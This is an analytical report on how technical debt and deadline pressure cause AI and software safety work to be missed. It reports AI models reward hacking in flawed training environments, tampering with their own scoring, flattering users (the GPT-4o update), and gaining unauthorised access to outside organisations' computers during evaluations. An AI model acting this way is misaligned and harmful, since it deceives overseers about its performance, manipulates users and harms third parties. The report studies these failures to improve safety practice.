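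Selvanayagam and colleagues report that developers almost never remove the first admitted debt in a file, although they remove about half of all admitted debt. They conclude that early shortcuts become part of the design and are practically permanent. This is plausible, but the published figures are inconsistent. The projects without machine learning had 14,805 admitted debts in 10,359 files, so at most 4,446 of them came after the first one in their file. A removal rate of 55.8 per cent implies about 8,260 removals, of which only 432 were first debts. That leaves about 7,830 removals of later debts, which is more than the number of later debts that existed. The two rates must be based on different counts, and the overall removal rate is not a sound basis for policy until the discrepancy is explained.

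In *A First Look at the Lifecycle of DL-Specific Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, Recupito, De Martino and colleagues (2025) traced 185 admitted debts in 40 deep-learning projects to the changes that introduced them. Developers added 81 in the first quarter of a project's changes, 98 in the middle half and 6 in the last quarter. The middle half covers twice as many changes as the first quarter, so developers added debt at the highest rate in the first quarter.

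The researchers could classify 181 debts by the work in progress, of which 64 came from new features and 55 from bug fixes. The bug-fix figure matters for safety because a hurried repair after a failed test can add debt. But the sample leaves out debt that developers had already repaired. It also comes from an earlier collection of comments, so it excludes debt added after that collection ended, which may partly explain the low figure for the last quarter.

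All of these studies count debt that developers admit to, so a careful team that notes its shortcuts will look worse than a careless one that doesn't. Admitted debt is also a poor measure of missing safety work, because a team that never wrote a safety test has no code in which to leave a comment about it. In the LLM projects, only 8 per cent of the debt concerned evaluation and 4 per cent concerned alignment, compared with 30 per cent for deployment and monitoring. Selvanayagam and colleagues infer that teams can change evaluation and alignment code quickly with little technical risk. This does not follow, because the figures don't account for how much code each stage has.

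### Does the debt cause harm?

Reviewers have begun to link technical debt to safety. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, published in July 2026, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of debt. They sorted these by cause into seven classes, which range from data and algorithms to documentation and testing, and linked them to 6 safety hazards and 12 security vulnerabilities. They also collected 34 guidelines for dealing with the debts, but only 8 concern safety and the rest concern security.

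A team could use this as a list of places to look for hazards. If its system has undeclared consumers, for instance, it can ask how an update would affect each of them. But the links come from the reviewers' reading of the literature, so they show that researchers consider a connection plausible, not how often a debt leads to an accident. The earlier studies in the review's comparison don't estimate that frequency either. Bhatia and colleagues did not address safety directly, and a 2024 survey recorded what 53 practitioners believed the effects of debt to be.

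In August, the same group extended its list to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks using other software. *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) lists a counterpart in agent systems for each of the 31 debts. Glue code, which moves data between software packages that were not designed to work together, becomes the code that coordinates agents. Hidden feedback loops become loops in which agents reinforce each other's behaviour, and entanglement becomes a network of agents that depend on one another.

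These comparisons are reasonable, and the coordination code seems a particularly likely source of trouble. But Tukur and colleagues overstate the mapping when they call it an empirical contribution, because they collected no new data about agents. They reinterpreted their earlier list, reviewed the results independently and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow similar systems with and without a particular debt and count the failures, which neither paper did.

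### Debt in training environments

Training environments are software, and developers take shortcuts in them too. These shortcuts can do more harm than those in ordinary code because the model learns whatever behavior the environment rewards.

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to write a program that sorts lists, and always score the program on the same ten lists. When the model tries to write a sorting program, it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. When it writes down the ten sorted lists instead, it succeeds every time. Over many attempts, training will tend to make the model stop sorting and copy the answers. This is called reward hacking, and a developer who looks only at the scores will see what looks like steady progress.

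Fixing the scoring rule does not remove what the model has already learned. The developer has to train the habit out of the model or return to an earlier copy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview and went back to an earlier copy. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was earning a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

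By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automatic checks flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and new faults began to appear faster than old ones were fixed. Some training runs had also accidentally scored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the error to several misconfigurations, and found other problems in messy code that had accumulated over time. Eleven years earlier, Sculley and colleagues had described much the same problem, which they called configuration debt.

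In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software around them and wrote a specification that every environment and reward must follow. The people responsible for each environment used the time to test and fix it, and every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

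The share is high for environments already in production, but the post doesn't give the total number or say how many had each fault. A task that no model can solve might only waste computing time, while one that rewards cheating can change how the model behaves elsewhere. The freeze also didn't clear all the technical debt. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

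Anthropic also tested how training on such environments can affect a model. It trained a large model on 80 real environments that a model had exploited in an earlier run or that a quality review had found exploitable. It then tested the trained model in simulations that drew on recent security incidents, with another language model supplying the results of each action. The trained model attacked simulated systems outside its task and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

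This experiment is much better evidence than a reviewer's inference, because the comparison with the earlier copy shows what the training changed. But the developers chose all 80 environments for their faults, and most environments in a normal production mix are presumably sound. The experiment shows that enough debt of this kind can make a model dangerous, but not whether a mix in which 10 per cent of the environments were faulty would have a similar effect. The harm was also simulated, and the company was testing its own models.

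In July, Anthropic reported three harmful incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during evaluations. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet, and Anthropic says it had largely relied on that environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. The misconfiguration is well established as a cause. Anthropic also suspects, but has not established, that faulty training environments made the models more willing to act as they did.

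In a follow-up, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has renewed its efforts to repair or remove environments that reward bad behaviour, and expects this work to become harder as models improve. Checks on a training environment and later checks on the finished model can therefore both miss technical debt in the environment.

### When debt is a sound choice

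Sculley and colleagues accept that teams often have good strategic reasons to take on debt, but write that "all debt needs to be serviced". Simon, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Algorithm Debt in Machine and Deep Learning Systems*, note that debt may be inevitable in software development. They describe algorithm debt, which comes from implementing an algorithm inefficiently, as deliberately giving up later efficiency for an immediate benefit, such as simpler code or an earlier release.

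The case for technical debt is especially strong in machine learning because teams discard most of their experiments. Suppose a team tries ten ideas and keeps one, and writing clean code takes two extra days per idea, which adds 20 days in total. If the team instead writes rough code and later cleans up only the successful idea, it adds only 10 days even if the late clean-up takes five times as long. A rule against all shortcuts would slow this team down and probably lead it to try fewer ideas.

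This argument depends on the team knowing about the debt and repaying it. Simon and colleagues distinguish algorithm debt from an ordinary performance flaw partly by awareness. Many of the debts that Sculley and colleagues describe don't meet that condition. Teams don't choose to have undeclared consumers, and they can't weigh the drawbacks of a feedback loop they haven't noticed. Prototypes are also risky, because under time pressure a team may put one into production without the clean-up that justified writing it roughly.

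When to fix a shortcut also depends on whom it affects. A slow algorithm mostly wastes its developer's computing time, so the developer can reasonably decide when to fix it. A shortcut that weakens a safety check may harm other people, and the work still owed becomes safety debt, which needs its own record. In training environments, it is sensible to judge a shortcut by whether anyone will keep the resulting model. A rough scoring rule does little damage in a small, isolated trial if the developers delete the model afterwards. In a production run, the same rule can shape a model that millions of people use, so someone should test the rule before training starts.

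## What time pressure does to safety work

When a project runs late, the team can move the deadline, drop features or do some of the work less carefully. Safety tasks are among the easiest things to cut because a missing hazard analysis may go unnoticed for years, whereas customers notice a missing search button on the first day.

The order of the work makes this worse, because testing comes near the end of most projects and loses time when any earlier stage runs late. If design and coding overrun by three weeks and the release date stays fixed, a four-week test period shrinks to one week. In *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues reviewed 102 papers and found that more of them dealt with quality assurance than with any other stage of development. In one survey they cite, 75 per cent of 226 respondents named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing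 software, making it the most frequently named obstacle.

### When skipping a check pays

In this invented example, a developer can finish on time only by skipping a safety test. If she finishes late, she loses 5 points, perhaps through a worse appraisal. If she skips the test and somebody finds out, she loses 40. With a 10 per cent chance of discovery, she loses an average of 4 points by skipping the test, so she is better off skipping it than finishing late. She is better off finishing late once the chance of discovery exceeds 12.5 per cent (5 divided by 40).

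A manager can discourage skipping by making discovery more likely or by reducing the penalty for lateness. Halving the penalty for lateness or doubling the penalty for being caught skipping would each lower the break-even point to 6.25 per cent.

The developer's calculation does not include harm to outsiders. Suppose the missing test leaves a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do strangers 2,000 points of harm. The expected harm is 20 points, four times what she would lose by being late, but it affects her decision only if she cares about those people, or if the law or her employer makes her pay for some of the damage.

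### Austin's model of deadlines

Robert Austin of Harvard Business School studied a harder case in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001), in which the manager cannot detect shortcuts at all. *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes his example of a team that was late with the software for a new factory. The developers took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their part in it had become less obvious. The software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

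Basten, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of time pressure on software quality*, set out the mathematics. Two developers compete for the favour of one manager. Each task has a probability p of coming with an unrealistic deadline, and neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is realistic. A developer with a realistic deadline simply does good work. One with an unrealistic deadline must either report a delay or take a shortcut, and these choices have costs:

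- A developer who reports a delay while her colleague delivers on time looks bad and pays a career penalty, C.
- If one developer takes a shortcut, both pay a smaller penalty, Q₁, because poor software damages the company's image.
- If both take shortcuts, each pays Q₂, which is larger than Q₁ but smaller than C.

Suppose the colleague always reports delays honestly. She then delivers on time only when her deadline is realistic, which has a probability of 1 − p. The first developer therefore loses (1 − p)C on average by reporting a delay, and Q₁ by taking a shortcut. Reporting the delay is at least as good for her if (1 − p)C is no more than Q₁, that is, if p is at least 1 − Q₁/C.

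If C is 4 and Q₁ is 2, the threshold is 0.5. When 40 per cent of deadlines are unrealistic, the penalty for reporting a delay is 2.4 and the developer prefers the shortcut. When 60 per cent are unrealistic, the penalty is only 1.6, because her colleague is often late too and reporting carries less stigma.

This is why adding slack to a schedule can lead to more shortcuts. If a manager adds enough slack to reduce p from 0.6 to 0.4, the model predicts that developers will go from taking no shortcuts to taking one whenever a deadline is unrealistic, which is in 40 per cent of tasks. Adding more slack then reduces shortcuts, and at a p of 0.1 developers would take them in only 10 per cent of tasks. Austin recommends that managers add time to the estimates they use for planning, but give developers deadlines so tight that they often miss them.

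The advice depends on Austin's optimistic assumption that two developers will settle on honesty because both are better off that way. Above the threshold, mutual honesty is stable, but so is mutual corner-cutting, because a colleague who takes shortcuts is never late and always makes an honest developer look bad. Missing a deadline must also be genuinely acceptable, which is hard to arrange when the company has already announced the launch date.

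Basten and colleagues tested the model with these values of C and Q₁. In their first experiment, 48 students repeatedly chose between reporting a delay and taking a shortcut, without doing any programming. In the second, 124 students worked on small web-page programming tasks. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts when the deadline was unrealistic | Shortcuts in all rounds |
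|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Choices only | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| Choices only | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| Choices only | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Programming | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Programming | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| Programming | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| Programming | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Students with an unrealistic deadline generally took shortcuts less often as such deadlines became more common, although shortcuts never disappeared at the threshold, as the model predicts they should. But the overall quality of the software depends on the share of all rounds in which students took shortcuts, shown in the last column. In the programming experiment, this share was 26 per cent at the lowest level of pressure and 36 per cent at the highest, because students faced unrealistic deadlines much more often. Basten and colleagues conclude that quality is higher when unrealistic deadlines are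 more common, but their programming results suggest the opposite.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the main test treats each student's choices as independent. When the researchers compared pairs of students instead, the trend in the programming experiment was not significant. They also concede that making nine out of ten deadlines unrealistic might be unworkable.

### Testing and reviewing against the clock

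Most studies that measured results found that people under time pressure work faster and do worse work. Kuutila and colleagues counted nine papers in which pressure improved efficiency, two of them only up to a point, and two in which efficiency fell. They also counted nine papers in which pressure lowered quality and three in which it raised it. The quality count is rough, because all three papers that found an improvement are also among the nine, having measured more than one outcome or kind of pressure, and several of the differences could easily be due to chance.

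Some experiments found that time pressure raised efficiency without clearly lowering quality. In *Time Pressure* (2014), Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues asked 54 students to review written requirements and develop test cases from them. Most did this twice, once under time pressure and once without, using requirements for a cash machine and an online shop. To create the pressure, the researchers tied marks to speed, multiplying a student's score by 1.8 after 5 minutes, by 1 after 45 and by 0.2 after 85. Under pressure, efficiency rose by 1.28 standard deviations for test case development (a large effect) and by 0.65 for the review (a medium effect). The researchers found no significant drop in the quality of the test cases or the number of defects found.

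This is reasonable evidence that moderate pressure can cut wasted time from a short, well-structured task. It is weaker evidence that quality stayed the same, because the students found somewhat fewer defects under pressure and the experiment may have been too small to confirm a modest loss. The students also had to do the review, whereas a real project team facing a deadline can skip the review altogether. An experiment that gives everyone the task can't measure that effect.

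Extra people can sometimes make up for a shorter test period. In *More testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen had 130 students test software by hand. Some had a two-hour limit, and others had as long as they needed. Each student with a time limit found fewer defects, but five of them together, using 10 hours, found 71 per cent more than one student without a limit did in 9.9 hours. A company could shorten its test period and still find more defects if it hires enough testers and the defects are ones that a tester can find within two hours.

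Testers may not notice when time pressure has affected their work. *Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* (2018) reports two experiments with 87 graduate students. Time pressure significantly affected the share of test cases they identified correctly, but not how well they thought they had done. If this also holds for professionals, a tester's feeling that they had enough time isn't evidence that they did.

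The effect of time pressure also depends on the task. In an experiment on database queries that Kuutila and colleagues describe, people with less time did not work faster and got fewer queries right. At one telecom company, time pressure was chosen as the root cause of 40 per cent of defects overall, but 70 per cent of those in algorithms. Rerunning a fixed set of safety tests is probably more like the student review. Searching for unknown hazards seems closer to the difficult tasks, where people have no good way to speed up. Testers also tend to write more tests that match the specification than tests that depart from it. Salman, Turhan and colleagues treat this as confirmation bias in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*. A hurried tester who writes only matching tests will miss the hazards that the specification leaves out.

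### Shorter safety tests and competition

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's models for safety had days to do work that once took months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests. The report relied largely on unnamed sources, and the length of a test period only imperfectly measures the work done in it, as the experiment with five testers shows. But a cut from months to days is very large, and some dangers take time to find no matter how many people look.

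OpenAI has since accepted delays to do safety work, most clearly in its training pauses of 2026. The first pause came after its agents had attacked another company, so the pauses are weak evidence of how long testers get before an ordinary release.

Some of the time pressure comes from rivals. Suppose two companies each plan to test a new model for eight weeks. One cuts this to four weeks to release first and win customers, and the other does the same to keep up. The first company loses its lead, and both models get half the planned testing. Each company might prefer that both test for eight weeks, but a company that did so alone would risk falling behind. Austin's two developers are in the same position when p is below the threshold.

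OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to announce it publicly. This is more honest than lowering a standard in secret, but one careless company could still lead another to weaken its safeguards.

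Competition can also reward caution, since customers may leave a company after a serious accident. But that reward is distant and uncertain, while the benefit of releasing first is immediate. Not all deadlines come from competition. Kuutila and colleagues found that time pressure usually starts with poor estimates of how long the work will take, and that some companies treat long hours as proof of commitment.

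Urgency can also outlast its original cause. In a study that Kuutila and colleagues describe, researchers followed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew from four students to a company worth $125 million and then went bankrupt. Fast decisions helped it grow at first, but its managers came to believe they had to decide ever faster to survive. They deliberately created a sense of emergency and ended up ignoring valid objections.

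### When AI writes faster than people can review

Coding agents add to the pressure by producing more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that it should use AI to double its output per engineer within a year, measured in pull requests. Pull requests are proposed changes to the code that colleagues normally review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

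| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The company met its target, but AI probably caused only part of the increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5.

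The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes the company used to make, about 11 had no human review. It later made 310 changes in the same time, and about 99 had no human review, nine times as many. Reviewers commented on more changes than before, about 65 compared with 39, but they could not keep up with the increase. The company's official measure of success did not show this.

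Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to lead to a quick bug fix than to a new feature. This is fair evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. It is weaker evidence about safety, because people reverse a change when they notice a problem, and a missing access check can cause no visible problem until somebody exploits it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss incidents and some defects. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and placed no limits on its use, so other companies may have different results.

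### Can automated evaluation keep pace?

OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times is convincing for known, repeatable tests. A company can run thousands of them overnight on every new version of a model, which no human team could do, so it doesn't have to rely on results from an older version. The study by He and colleagues also gives the reply some support, because automated review covered most changes there without an obvious rise in faults.

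Running a test is only part of a safety task, however, because people still have to think of the hazard, judge the alarming results and decide what to do about them. Suppose automated tests flag 60 results for each new version of a model, and a specialist needs half a day to judge each one. Six specialists can clear them in a working week. If automation lets the company test twice as many versions, it needs twelve specialists, or the six have to dismiss alarms more quickly. Anthropic's backlog of faulty training environments in 2026 grew in a similar way.

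A company can also automate some of the judging, as OpenAI has done in its monitoring. But then it needs evidence that the automated judge is right, and He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated code reviewers.

More computers also can't shorten every test. OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved in ways that evaluations built for shorter tasks had missed, and a thousand parallel one-hour tests won't show what a model does on its third day of work. Repairs also take time. If a test finds a serious fault two days before launch and the model needs retraining, the company has to delay the launch or release a model it knows is faulty. Automation can make a short test period more thorough, but it doesn't justify setting the launch date before anyone has seen the results.

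### Deliberate pacing

In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) suggest planning when AI agents should wait for people. They distinguish speed (output per unit of time) from pace (how that speed is distributed over time). Deliberate pacing means adjusting when and how agents proceed so that people can understand important decisions and still change them. For example, a team might let an agent write routine code without interruption but make it stop before acting on a major design decision.

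It is difficult to decide when an agent should stop for a developer's review. If the agent chooses an outside software package and builds everything on it, a developer who objects at the end may have to discard most of the work. If the agent stops too early, the developer may not know enough to judge the choice.

In an invented ten-hour job, the agent makes such a choice after one hour, and one choice in 20 is bad. Without a pause, a bad choice wastes nine hours of the agent's time, which averages 27 minutes per job. A 30-minute review by a developer is hardly worth it, especially as her time probably costs more than the agent's. But if a bad choice could expose patients' records, the review matters more, because the exposure would do more harm than the wasted hours. A team that counts only development time when deciding where to pause will therefore pause too rarely for safety.

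Reichel and colleagues have not tested their proposal. They base it on 20 sources, 12 of them from outside academic publishing, which they found with searches such as "slow programming movement". Such searches naturally find people who favour slowing down, although a few of the sources defend speed in fast-changing markets. Most of the sources also assume that developers write the code themselves and can think while they do so. When an agent writes the code, it arrives quickly, but people still need time to think. To support their argument, Reichel and colleagues need to compare pauses before important decisions with continuous monitoring and with review at the end, and they plan to do so.

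Some older evidence comes from ordinary software development. Kuutila and colleagues describe a large company that scheduled a buffer period after several weeks of normal work. During this period, teams stopped coding, had no set tasks, and used the time to reflect and deal with unexpected problems. Teams with buffer periods kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. The study covered punctuality rather than missed safety tasks, but it suggests that stopping to think need not make a project late.

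## How safety tasks come to be missed

Time pressure and technical debt give people reasons to cut safety work, but a team can also miss a safety task that nobody meant to cut. This can happen in at least five ways, which need different remedies. The table illustrates them using the hypothetical pneumonia classifier, where the task is to test the model on images from portable X-ray machines.

| How the task is missed | What happens in the X-ray project | Step that would expose it |
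|---|---|---|
| Never listed | Nobody plans a test with portable machines | A hazard analysis, or a comparison of the plan with the written requirements |
| No owner | The developers expect the hospital to run the test, and the hospital expects the developers to | Naming one person for each task during planning |
| Wrong version or conditions | The developers test version 3 but deliver version 4, or they test only with fixed machines | A gate that compares what the team tested with what it will release |
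| Result not acted on | The test shows many missed cases, but the report stays in a folder | A gate that requires a decision and a reason for every bad result |
| Gone stale | The test is sound, but a year later the hospital buys different machines | A change review that reopens every test the change affects |

Of the five, an ordinary checklist would reveal only the test without an owner, as an empty box.

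### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health and risky behaviour.

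OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a new version goes through:

1. Offline evaluations use fixed sets of questions to measure mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
2. In expert testing, experienced model designers talk to the model and judge whether its behaviour feels right.
3. Safety evaluations can block a launch. They mostly concern malicious users, but also cover answers about subjects such as suicide and health.
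4. In an A/B test, a small number of users try the new version, and OpenAI looks at their ratings and how they use it.

OpenAI also tests for severe risks and does red-teaming when a model may be at the frontier. For this update, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy.

People at OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. A hazard analysis would therefore have added little to what the company already knew. A traceability check, which matches each requirement in the Model Spec to the evaluation that tests it, would have shown that no evaluation tested for sycophancy. In the V-model,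 teams do this matching while they write the requirements.

The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on the same kind of user rating as the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If users reward flattery, an A/B test based on their ratings makes a more flattering model look like an improvement.

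OpenAI had also tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. Separate tests could not show whether the combined model was safe. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but did not test it for sycophancy.

Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against measurements that looked good, and released the update. It later described this as the wrong decision.

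OpenAI considered the testers' remarks before overruling them, so this differs from a case where nobody acted on a result. It described the decision as a choice between releasing and withholding the update, but it could also have waited a few days and asked the testers to work out what felt off. A gate that required an explanation for each unresolved concern would have prompted this, though it would also delay some harmless updates.

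OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence is qualitative. The second promise is more useful for problems that nobody has measured yet, since a sycophancy evaluation detects little besides sycophancy. In its account, OpenAI doesn't report how many testers objected or how strongly, so its decision is hard to judge.

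### The open test environments of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents of unauthorised access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Six of these runs had affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the access.

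The evaluations ran in environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. The environments were supposed to be closed to the internet, and Anthropic told the models in their instructions that this was the case. Nobody had adequately checked, and the environments did have internet access.

Anthropic attributes the error to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew about the open connection. Either could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the logs during the runs, or reviewed the records more thoroughly afterwards. Checking for an open connection looks like a task without an owner, because each company could assume the other had closed the environment. But Anthropic doesn't describe how they divided the work, so it's also possible that neither had listed the check as a task.

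Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to complete them, but it does not settle which company should have verified the connection. Irregular was conducting its own investigation, and its account might differ. A written division of tasks, with one named person responsible for testing the connection, would have exposed the gap before the first run. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

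Reviewing a sample of the records afterwards would have been much less reliable. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts later. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and a sample of one run in ten a 47 per cent chance. Reviewers might have found more runs by looking for any internet access instead of actual harm. But trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment would have taken less effort and would probably have revealed the open connection before any harm occurred.

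Anthropic's July review missed a set of transcripts. The company had used an AI-driven search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside reviewer. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. It also engaged METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

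Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning, as the company acknowledged on 9 September, because they tested the models under other conditions. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. OpenAI's evaluations of its long-running model had a similar weakness because they suited shorter tasks. A team could find such gaps by listing every setting in which a model will run, including the company's own evaluations, and comparing that list with the settings in the audit.

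The judgement that these test environments were fairly safe may also have become outdated. Anthropic started running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with a set of 40 exercises. It now says that an environment with only fictional targets can appear low-risk, but that developers have to think about this differently as models become more capable. A more capable model can make a risk assessment out of date even if the environment hasn't changed. A change review for each new model would have prompted developers to reassess the risk.

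Anthropic also had a weak warning about one of the models involved, Mythos 5, before its release. Anthropic had trained two versions, the first partly in environments designed to teach the model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic left these environments out of the second version's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazy. The second version did slightly worse in alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic chose the second version because employees found it much more usable.

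Anthropic now thinks removing those environments was a mistake. As with GPT-4o, people saw a possible warning but gave more weight to a clear preference for the more pleasant model. The decision was more defensible than it may look now, because a small difference can easily be due to chance. Repeating the evaluations, with a limit set in advance on how much worse the results could get, might have shown whether the decline was real.

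How far the open connection explains the incidents is also debatable. In July, Anthropic considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore of the security company ESET went further and called the case "a clear design fault", since a model can reach the outside world only if people give it access. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and that the models' behaviour was also misaligned. It still thinks that a properly closed environment would have prevented the incidents. Two safety tasks had therefore failed, and doing either one well might have prevented them.

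### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

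The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not correctly predict her path.

WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes a finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The NTSB explains that the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crossing might want to cross the road. It could still predict this from the person's movements, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

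Uber knew that people cross roads in such places. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train the human operators of its cars to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians during tests. But the software design did not adequately account for this hazard. Comparing the training scenarios with the software requirements would have exposed the omission.

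Responsibility for safety was also weak. The division that tested the cars had no safety department and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also had to act as safety manager, with no experience in safety management. The safety work was formally assigned to someone, but that person also ran the operation whose risks needed assessing. Reviewers would probably have found the problem during planning if they had checked whether each person responsible for a safety task had enough time, expertise and independence.

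Uber also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Any earlier safety tests of the standard Volvo's braking therefore no longer applied. Uber's own emergency braking was weaker. It waited one second after detecting an emergency, and it braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Volvo's simulations suggest that the standard car might have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

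In September and October 2017, Uber went from two operators in each car to one. A new tablet had simplified the second operator's job of recording unusual events, and using one operator per car let Uber run more test cars. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators. Any earlier judgement that human supervision was sufficient had assumed two people, so it was out of date once Uber removed one. Uber should have reassessed the risk in a change review.

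Each change may have seemed small because other protections remained. Suppose that, of the crashes the software and the main operator missed, the Volvo's braking would fail to prevent one in five and a second operator would fail to prevent half. If these failures are independent, one crash in ten would get past both. Removing the braking makes such crashes five times as frequent, removing the second operator makes them twice as frequent, and removing both makes them ten times as frequent. Someone has to assess the combined effect, which is difficult if different people decide on each change.

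The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. But research had long shown that people are bad at supervising automation that rarely fails, so Uber should have planned for some inattention.

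Uber had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. It acted on each case, but the cases were also evidence that operators were an unreliable safeguard. Reviewing all 18 together might have led Uber to monitor attention continuously, which it started doing after the crash. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash.

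The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their inattention contributed to the crash. It cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing too, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have affected.

Uber later restored the second operator, kept the Volvo's braking active and changed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber claimed, according to Fortune, that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Like OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, this is weak evidence, because Uber already knew the details of the crash.

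### Where the cases don't fit

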